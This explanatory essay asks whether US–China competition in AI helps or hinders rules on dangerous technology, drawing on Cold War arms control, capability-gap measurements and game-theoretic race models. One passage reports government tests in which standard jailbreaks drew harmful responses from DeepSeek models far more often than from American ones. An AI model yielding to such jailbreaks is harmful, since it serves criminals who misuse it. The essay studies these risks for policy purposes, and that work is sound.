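# Does US–China Competition in AI Help or Harm the Regulation of Dangerous Technologies?

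## The question, the rivalry and the kinds of rule involved

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and many officials in both countries believe they must not come second. The two states are in a rivalry, meaning that each treats the other's gain as its own loss. This rivalry has developed alongside a worry that advanced AI is a dangerous technology, like nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Dangerous technologies are those whose misuse or failure could kill or harm very many people. The question is how the rivalry affects the regulation of such technologies. Regulation here means any binding or declared rule that limits how people build, sell or use a technology, whether a national law, an agreement between two states or a treaty among many.

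There are roughly three views. Some people think rivalry leads to rules, citing the treaties on outer space and nuclear energy that the United States and the Soviet Union made during the Cold War. Others think it prevents or weakens rules, and that it also splits the internet, increases cyber conflict and concentrates power and wealth. A third group wants the United States to win the race first and regulate later. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a similar position.

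### Three kinds of rule

Rivalry may well encourage some rules and discourage others, depending on whom they bind. Much of the disagreement about its effect comes from treating all regulation as the same.

Domestic rules bind a state's own developers. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and reports on how companies developed and secured their systems. Such rules burden the country's own companies, while a rival may benefit from the added safety without sharing the burden. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, made that burden its main argument and urged Congress to regulate lightly so that the United States could stay ahead of China.

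Rules against the rival limit what the other side can get, usually through export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods or knowledge abroad or require a license for it. American rules on advanced chips are an example. Rivalry produces such rules almost by definition, so they are weak evidence that competition favors regulation. A chip control affects who can build a powerful model and how fast, but it imposes no duty of care on the builder.

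Shared rules, which bind both states, range from full treaties to modest arrangements such as the direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. Rivalry both encourages and hinders such rules, because two states have most to gain from limiting the things they might use against each other but also trust each other least about those things.

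A single event can affect all three kinds of rule differently. If a Chinese company releases a model that matches the best American ones, Congress might drop a testing requirement, the Commerce Department might tighten controls on chip sales, and diplomats might open talks. Whether rivalry helped regulation in that case depends on which rules are meant.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

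American companies lead at the frontier, the small group of most capable models at any given time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three real contestants there: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery giant Meituan. A domestic rule for frontier developers would need to cover three companies in the United States but a large and changing group in China.

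Analysts often measure the gap in months by finding an earlier model that did about as well on tests as the trailing model and counting the time between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Newer estimates for 2026 come from Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Several of these concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whereas closed models stay on the developer's servers.

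| Measured by | Model | Test | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broad set of benchmarks, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of any country | General index, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |

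DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind on one of these tests and five on another, so the choice of test affects the measured gap about as much as the progress people hope to measure. The gap in cyber skills does seem to have shrunk from the six to ten months that UK AISI measured for open-weight models released through most of 2025. UK AISI cautioned that the new result cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

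The newest Chinese model with detailed results is Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of the visible part of a website, in a ranking based on people's preferences; the headline on the news was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

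That conclusion holds for some tasks and fails badly for others. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, K3 solved about 39 percent of the problems and some American models came close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American institutes. One used a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing through any of them, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. The tests were preliminary and the simulated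 network had no defenders, but the differences are too large to be explained by either point.

Some accounts give the gap as a percentage, which looks tiny but is consistent with a lag of several months. The Next Web (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent as of March, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave around 3 percent in October. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 150, so the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026 is about 5 percent, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also roughly 8 points apart.

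On the 2026 measurements, the American lead is about four to eight months, though it was absent in front-end coding in July and wide in hard mathematics. The lead may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). All of these comparisons cover only models that companies have shown to the public, so models that laboratories in either country have kept private could change the estimate.

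The American advantage is much larger in chips. Epoch AI estimated that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though its data miss some owners. American-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chinese companies have turned to domestic suppliers. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though rated speed may overstate how Huawei's chips perform in practice. Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware.

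China is ahead in open-weight models. The two that UK AISI picked as likely leaders in cyber were both Chinese, and K3 has since outperformed them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, considers it an open question in *Two Loops* (2026) whether Chinese companies prefer openness or adopted it because they lacked chips. The effect on regulation is the same either way. A developer can watch how customers use a closed model, ban some of them and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this and users can strip out the safeguards, so a law that binds the developer affects only what happens before release.

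It is less clear which country's AI has more users overall. Chinese models dominate the usage rankings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and OpenRouter, a marketplace for them, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Price is a large part of the reason, as Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) also found. But these platforms mostly serve developers, so their rankings leave out people who use a company's own chatbot on their phones.

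### Arms control and its difficulties

Four ideas from earlier rivalries recur in arguments about US–China competition in AI. Arms control means limits that rivals agree to place on weapons, or on their testing, deployment or use. In a 1987 treaty, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each sent inspectors to the other's missile bases to count what was there and watch the missiles being destroyed. Such inspections are a form of verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement.

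Those missiles had no civilian use, which made them easier to give up. AI that can break into software is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. To repair its browser, a company needs to know which flaws an attacker could exploit. An intelligence service needs the same knowledge to break into a foreign ministry's computers. Banning the capability would therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

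In a race to the bottom, competitors each lower their standards for fear that the others will. Suppose two laboratories would both rather spend three months testing a new model than release it untested. If each suspects that the other will skip the tests and take the customers, both may skip them, though neither wanted to. States can do the same. CNAS sees a danger of such a race in human genetic engineering, where American and Chinese scientists are among the first to face the choices it raises and their governments have agreed on little. Verification matters here too, because a promise to keep standards up won't reassure competitors who cannot check it.

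### How to tell whether rivalry made the difference

Rules and rivalries often appear in the same decade, and it is tempting to conclude that one caused the other. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the rivalry come before the rule?
2. Do the records show the rivalry as a motive?
3. Would the rule have come without it?
4. Was the rule binding, and did the parties obey it?

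The question about timing is easy to answer, but it rules out only the weakest claims. Records need more careful reading. Minutes, letters and negotiating instructions are better evidence than speeches, because a politician who wants a policy for other reasons may still cite a foreign rival to win support for it.

The hardest question is whether a rule would have been adopted without the rivalry. The answer is always a judgment about likelihood. An accident, a public protest or an industry's wish for uniform standards may have been enough alone. The European Union, which is outside the contest, passed its AI Act although, as Brookings observed, Europe had contributed very few of the world's large language models. A government evidently does not need to be in or near the lead to want AI rules, which makes it harder to credit rivalry when Washington or Beijing adopts something similar.

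Asking whether rules are obeyed avoids judging regulation by the number of agreements signed. A non-binding declaration may still do some good, for example if officials on both sides begin to talk regularly, but it would be odd to give it the same weight as a treaty under which inspectors watched missiles being cut up.

The same test applies to rules that governments abandon. Donald Trump promised before taking office to repeal Biden's executive order, and repealed it in January 2025. The rivalry was already under way, and he had described AI as a way to "take the lead over China", so the answers on timing and motive are both yes. But Brookings also reported that he had promised to regulate technology in general more lightly, so he might have repealed the order even if China had built no AI models.

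## The case that rivalry brings rules about

People who think that rivals can regulate a dangerous technology often point to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while racing to the moon. In *Lessons from history* (2020), Verity Harding, formerly the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, proposes the treaty as a model for AI. She writes that governments achieved it "at a time at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world". She admits that its drafters foresaw neither cheap satellites nor private companies such as SpaceX. But she thinks its narrowness was "a feature and not a flaw", because a short text on a few principles was ready before anyone walked on the moon.

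This supports the modest claim that rivals can make rules. Harding only partly supports the stronger claim that rivalry helps to produce them. She credits President Kennedy's ambition to reach the moon with prompting governments to make policy for space. But she also finds the idea of an AI arms race between the United States and China "too reductive", and in her later book, *AI Needs You*, she rejects the comparison of AI with the atomic bomb. The stronger claim needs an explanation of how competition leads to rules. There are several possible mechanisms, and they lead to different kinds of rule.

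### Fear of the other side

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known argument from fear in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). In the Cold War each superpower first tried to get ahead. Once both could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, more weapons made neither side safer. Each still wanted the other to show restraint, and could get that only by offering the same. Even earlier, the two governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout.

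A little algebra shows when this works. Suppose a state gains g from having a dangerous capability and loses h if its rival has it. Without an agreement, both build it, and the state's payoff is g − h. If they agree not to build it, and the state complies but its rival cheats with probability p, the state's expected payoff is −ph. Agreeing is therefore better when (1 − p)h is greater than g. If h is 10 and g is 6, the agreement is better if the chance of cheating is below 40 percent.

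Supporters of this view argue that rivalry increases the harm each country expects from a dangerous capability in the other's hands. But rivalry also increases what each country expects to gain from having the capability itself, because an advantage is worth more against a rival than against a friend, and it probably makes cheating more likely. Fear of a rival therefore favors limits mainly on capabilities that would do much more harm in the rival's hands than good in one's own, and only if cheating would be detected.

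The main difficulty with AI is that cheating could go undetected. Kissinger and Allison concede that warheads were physical objects each side could count, whereas AI is digital and its deployment is hard to observe. They also concede that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They therefore expect proposals for a pause to fail, and hope instead for limits on the most dangerous advances and uses.

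*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, applies the argument to misuse and accidents rather than war. Knight and Singer argue that a model from either country could cause a catastrophe anywhere, so neither country benefits from a race that makes one more likely. But fear can also undermine safety. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) warns that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing on that point while still competing hard.

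### A deal between two

Agreements are easier with fewer parties. Among 190 states, each can hope that the others will bear the burden while it carries on as before. When there are only two, neither can free-ride, because a refusal by either ends the deal. Kissinger and Allison saw such an opening in 2023, when only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most sophisticated models. They called it a narrow window and urged Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI arms control privately that November. Singer (2026) argues that some measures, such as better security at biological laboratories, must be global, but that the two powers have to build the foundation.

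The premise has held up only in part. The two countries still dominate the training of frontier models. But Kissinger and Allison described Chinese companies building proprietary counterparts to ChatGPT, and the strongest Chinese models now have open weights, so a third country can run a model some months behind the frontier without training one. Private companies also build most of the technology, as Kissinger and Allison pointed out, so a deal between the two presidents would achieve little unless each then bound the companies at home.

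Knight and Singer want a narrow, stable dialogue in which the two countries work out how to test models for dangerous abilities without revealing their particular methods of attack. One such test would measure whether people in a secure laboratory can make a dangerous compound faster with a model's help than with published literature alone, perhaps using a harmless experiment as a stand-in. The talks would also cover filters and usage restrictions applied outside the model, but not the model's inner workings. This is much less than a treaty and should be easier to agree on, because neither side gives up any capability. For the same reason, it would constrain nobody until a government or company adopted the results.

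### Keeping it from third parties

Rivals may find it easier to agree on what others should not have. Kissinger and Allison call the Cold War superpowers "duopolists" who both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Terrorists who stole a Soviet warhead could have used it on an American city, so each side also had an interest in how well the other secured its weapons. American scientists even shared information with the Soviet Union about technology to prevent unauthorized use.

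The two countries' interest in each other's safeguards carries over to AI fairly well. In US government research that Knight and Singer cite, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time and from comparable American models 8 percent of the time. Because criminals in any country can use the Chinese models, Washington benefits from better Chinese safeguards even if it does not trust Beijing on any other matter.

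After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Keeping models from nonstate actors is probably the most promising route to a shared rule, since neither power has to give up anything it would use against the other. A serious rule would affect China more, though, because it would stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of their most dangerous models but change little for American companies with closed models.

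### A threat that legislators take seriously

Legislators who dislike burdens on business may still vote for a security measure. If a new model shows an alarming ability and officials warn that a foreign government could use it or build its own, members of Congress who would have blocked a consumer protection bill might support controls.

Washington moved toward regulating advanced AI models in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding holes in cyber defenses for public release. By May Congress was urging the White House to respond to the threat from such models, Axios reported. The administration abandoned its hands-off approach and considered ordering government vetting of new models, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, a magazine article from that year. The National Committee on United States–China Relations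 (NCUSCR) describes lawmakers and regulators weighing export controls and licensing to limit foreign access to advanced American models. These limits are weaker evidence for the supporters' case than vetting, because they would be aimed at China, while vetting would regulate developers at home.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, centers its case on each country's self-interest. It expects the most important decisions to come from within the United States and China, each of which can reduce the risks of AI for its own security "regardless of what the other does". Such rules don't require the two countries to trust each other or verify compliance. However, a government acting out of self-interest guards mainly against harm to itself. Carnegie still wants talks between the two countries because some catastrophes would cross borders.

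Nur Laiq's *Want AI Regulation?* reverses the order, calling in its full title for a US–China deal first. Laiq compares the AI race to a nuclear buildup in which private laboratories compete to make the bombs. One good reason to put the deal first is that, if it bound both countries, domestic rules would no longer burden only American companies. The timing of events so far favors Carnegie, because Congress was demanding action four months before the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel. But demanding action is easy, and Laiq's order may still be right for rules that would slow American companies down.

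### Prestige from writing the rules

A government gains standing when other countries adopt its rules, and its own companies already comply with them. A rival that proposes no rules may have to accept those of others, so one proposal tends to provoke another. Governments that are behind in AI have a particular reason to promote their own rules. Tech Policy Press' *The chicken or the egg of AI regulation* names China and, even more, the European Union as examples.

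China, the United States and Britain each acted on AI governance within about two weeks in autumn 2023. On October 18, a day after the United States tightened its chip export controls, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological barriers to hold others back. Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30. Two days later, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on safe AI. Potter and Rainford (2023), in *Global AI regulation*, asked whether this was "a race to set the rules".

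The United States and China were not the only governments in what looks like a race to set rules for AI. Britain was hosting the summit, and the European Union was negotiating the final terms of its AI Act. Biden's order also followed voluntary safety pledges that leading AI companies had made at the White House in July. He would probably have issued a similar order without any Chinese initiative, though perhaps not two days before a summit.

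The competition then moved to the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the United States led a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July China led one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and each country supported the other's text. Rivalry produced two resolutions where there might otherwise have been one, or none. But both dealt only with non-military AI, so they left out the uses that each country fears most from the other.

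China next proposed a permanent body, calling for a global AI cooperation organization on July 26, 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The Trump administration had published an AI plan entitled *Winning the Race* three days earlier. A Chinese official said that the body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

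For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Eight more signed at the end of the month, among them Vietnam and Iran (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*). The United States has not joined.

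The organization is still getting started, and China wants it to focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi has promised 5,000 training places over five years, and describes the project as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

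| Proposal or rule | Date | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Nobody |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Federal agencies and developers of the largest US models, until Trump's repeal in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Nobody |
| US-led UN resolution | March 2024 | Nobody |
| China-led UN resolution | July 2024 | Nobody |
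| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | States that ratify, once it is in force |

Only the executive order put duties on AI developers, and it lasted less than 15 months. The 2026 agreement is a treaty, but it mainly creates an organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarizes the agreement's aims as cooperation, global governance and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and the summary includes no limit on what anyone may build.

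### Smuha's "race to AI regulation"

Rules can also help a country compete for business. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, argues that competition to develop AI sets off a competition to regulate it. Good rules reduce the risks, so people trust the technology and use it more. They also give companies legal certainty, which can attract investment. A country that regulates early may also gain a first-mover advantage. If this is right, a government that wants to win the race to AI has a selfish reason to regulate well.

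Smuha does not claim that the rules will be strict. Governments may compete to find the best balance between protection and innovation (a race to the top) or to offer companies the lightest burden (a race to the bottom). Her definition of regulation also includes subsidies, tax rebates, fast-track visas for AI workers, and even a decision to leave a matter to the market. A country could therefore compete hard on regulation, as she defines it, without restricting any dangerous model.

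Her argument also concerns markets more than security. If strict rules make a medical AI product more trustworthy, hospitals may prefer it, which helps offset the developer's cost of compliance. A developer gets no comparable reward for withholding a cyber weapon. The advantage of regulating first has also been uncertain. The European Union passed the AI Act early, but Axios reported that in May 2026 the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay its AI rules, partly because Europe wanted to attract startups and keep access to the most advanced models. *AI regulation* (2025), an article in Theoretical Inquiries in Law, predicts that countries with similar interests will form clubs with common rules, while differing interests and high stakes make wider agreement harder. The United States and China seem unlikely to join the same club.

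### Can prestige produce constraints?

One objection is that governments seeking prestige will write declarations, which bring most of the credit with almost none of the burden. Most of the table supports this, as does the experience of other bodies. Quartz quotes Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, as saying that the AI principles of groups such as the OECD and the G20 "don't really have teeth". Even a binding treaty may not help much. The Council of Europe opened one on AI for signature in 2024, and Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* reports that a legal expert who had contributed to the drafting told Reuters that negotiators had "watered down" the text into broad principles.

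Supporters can reply that declarations sometimes lead to binding rules, as when the UN's 1963 declaration on outer space became the basis of the 1967 treaty. They can also point to gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. Knight and Singer recount that the Chinese government at first hailed the work, but punished him after an outcry from scientists around the world. International bodies pressed China to raise its standards, and a bipartisan group of US senators proposed cooperation to prevent a race to the bottom. China then outlawed unauthorized editing of genes that parents pass on to their children, and required central government approval for research on human gene editing.

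So concern for its standing can lead China to adopt binding law, at least on paper. The case is weaker evidence about rivalry, because the pressure came from scientists and international bodies as well as from Washington, and the senators were asking for cooperation. It also differs from most AI diplomacy, because He had done one identifiable thing that almost everyone condemned, and China could restore its reputation by forbidding it. Nobody can identify exactly when a country has failed to develop AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. Concern for prestige would influence governments more if they promised something specific, such as not allowing the release of a model that had failed a named test, because other countries could then see when one of them broke its word.

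## The case that rivalry prevents or weakens rules

If a rule slows a country's AI companies, a rival without such a rule may overtake them. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks from technology, thinks fear of being overtaken explains why AI has so few guardrails in the United States and China. He called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma" because neither country wants "to be the first to hit the brakes", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *There's A 'Deeply Dangerous' Arms Race Emerging On Global Stage*.

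### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give payoffs for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every intellectual task. They think these payoffs are wrong but reflect what supporters of racing believe. The first number in each cell below is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. Only the ranking of each country's payoffs matters, not their size.

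| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

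These payoffs affect the three kinds of rule differently. A domestic rule that slows American companies while China races lowers the American payoff from 2 to 0, so Congress has a reason to reject it. A shared rule would give both countries 3, but each could get 4 by cheating, so neither would trust the other without verification. Export controls avoid this problem because they slow only the rival. If the dilemma is real, we would expect many rules against the rival, few strict domestic rules and hardly any shared ones.

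*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the same argument in a formula. A state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. A state that pauses to make its AI safer falls behind and becomes less secure, so both states cut safety to the lowest workable level. The justification is that defeat is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. But the formula counts only capability, so a catastrophe doesn't lower either state's security, which makes the conclusion nearly inevitable. A more convincing model would include the harm from a catastrophe and show whether the states would still cut safety.

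### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is their enmity, or how much they mind another team winning. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. With e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

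The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, so teams have less reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. The table applies their formulas to µ = 2.

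| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity and more teams increase the risk. More information does too, which surprised them. Teams that can see how close the race is cut safety when it is close. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting safety does, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting safety, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

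The enmity result most directly supports the view that rivalry undermines safety. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 23 to 42 percent. The last column probably fits the United States and China best. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today each country can test many of the other's models within days of their release, but neither can see what the other's laboratories keep private.

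### Rules for one side and rules for both

The case of two teams with known capabilities also shows what a safety rule might do. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The rival can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the rival values that outcome at 1 − e. The rival has no reason to undercut the leader if

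s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. The last three rows below add a rule that sets a minimum safety level, or floor. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such rules, so these rows are an extension of their model, not results from their paper. In these rows, a leader who can no longer win is assumed to stay at the floor.

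| Rule | Winner | Disaster risk | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Leader | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.3 on the leader only | Rival | About 90% | 0 | About 0.1 |
| Floor of 0.9 on the leader only | Rival | About 30% | 0 | About 0.7 |
| Floor of 0.9 on both | Leader | 0% | 1 | 0 |

If a rule requires only the leader to keep a safety level of at least 0.9, the rival wins by choosing a level just under 0.7. The rule cuts everyone's risk of disaster from 80 to about 30 percent. But it also cuts the leader's payoff from 0.2 to 0, so in this example rivalry prevents the rule if the leader's government considers only its own payoff.

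A weak safety rule that binds only the leader is worse than no rule. If the rule sets the leader's minimum safety level anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the leader loses the race to a rival that takes even greater risks. With a minimum of 0.3, for example, the rival must let its own safety level fall below 0.1 to win.

When both teams must meet the safety floor of 0.9, the leader's advantage is large enough for it to choose total safety and still win. If enmity is 1, the rival gains nothing from this rule because its payoff is 0 either way, but if enmity is 0.5, the rule raises its payoff from 0.2 to 0.5. Intense rivalry therefore increases the danger and also removes the trailing country's reason to accept the rule that would end it. In AI the trailing country is usually China, which may want something else, such as access to chips, in return for agreeing to a common safety standard.

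The model leaves out too much for its percentages to be forecasts. Each team chooses its safety level once, only the winner's precautions matter, and every precaution slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding unequal enmity, uncertain knowledge and changes over time. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object in a report from the research organization RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, that the model does not explain why the teams invest in speed at all.

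The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of AI competition assume the winner takes all, although several advanced systems may coexist. It also notes that few of these models try to quantify the effects of regulation. American and Chinese companies whose technology is a few months apart already sell competing AI systems to the same customers. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, there is less reason to give up safety for speed.

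### If disaster is worse than defeat

The 2013 model's most important omission is that even bitter rivals may prefer defeat to disaster. In the model, a disaster is worth 0 and enmity cannot exceed 1, so a team at full enmity minds defeat exactly as much as catastrophe. Many people would consider human extinction far worse than a Chinese or American victory. Including that preference can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the other does too.

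Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is a trust dilemma. The usual justification for such a race is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, racing also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and threatens liberal democracy. States that care most about survival should then prefer to cooperate.

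An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when the game changes. Suppose that winning is worth W, doom costs D, and the winner's AI causes doom with probability p. If neither side builds, both get 0. A country that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

p > W/(W + D).

If the risk of doom is above a certain threshold, each country prefers to pause as long as the other does. The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good. But if the other country builds anyway, the risk exists either way, and building at least gives a country a chance to win. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

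*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2013 model. Two states each choose whether to pause or race. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of victory. When the harm is very high, both states pause. When it is low and the states are almost level, both race. Between these extremes there are two other cases. One is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In the other, called "subversion", the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Subversion resembles the one-sided floor, except that the leader restrains itself voluntarily.

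Roussel and colleagues believe that a pause is becoming more attractive because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures, and polls in which majorities of Americans supported slowing down. This is good evidence about researchers and the public, but in the model, only the two governments' fears matter. Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he values victory highly. Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, so rapid progress could make restraint harder even as it makes people more afraid.

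The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues has less hopeful results. In it, two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, though cooperation becomes more stable. The results are pessimistic partly because the model assumes that exactly one country will certainly develop AGI, which rules out a lasting pause.

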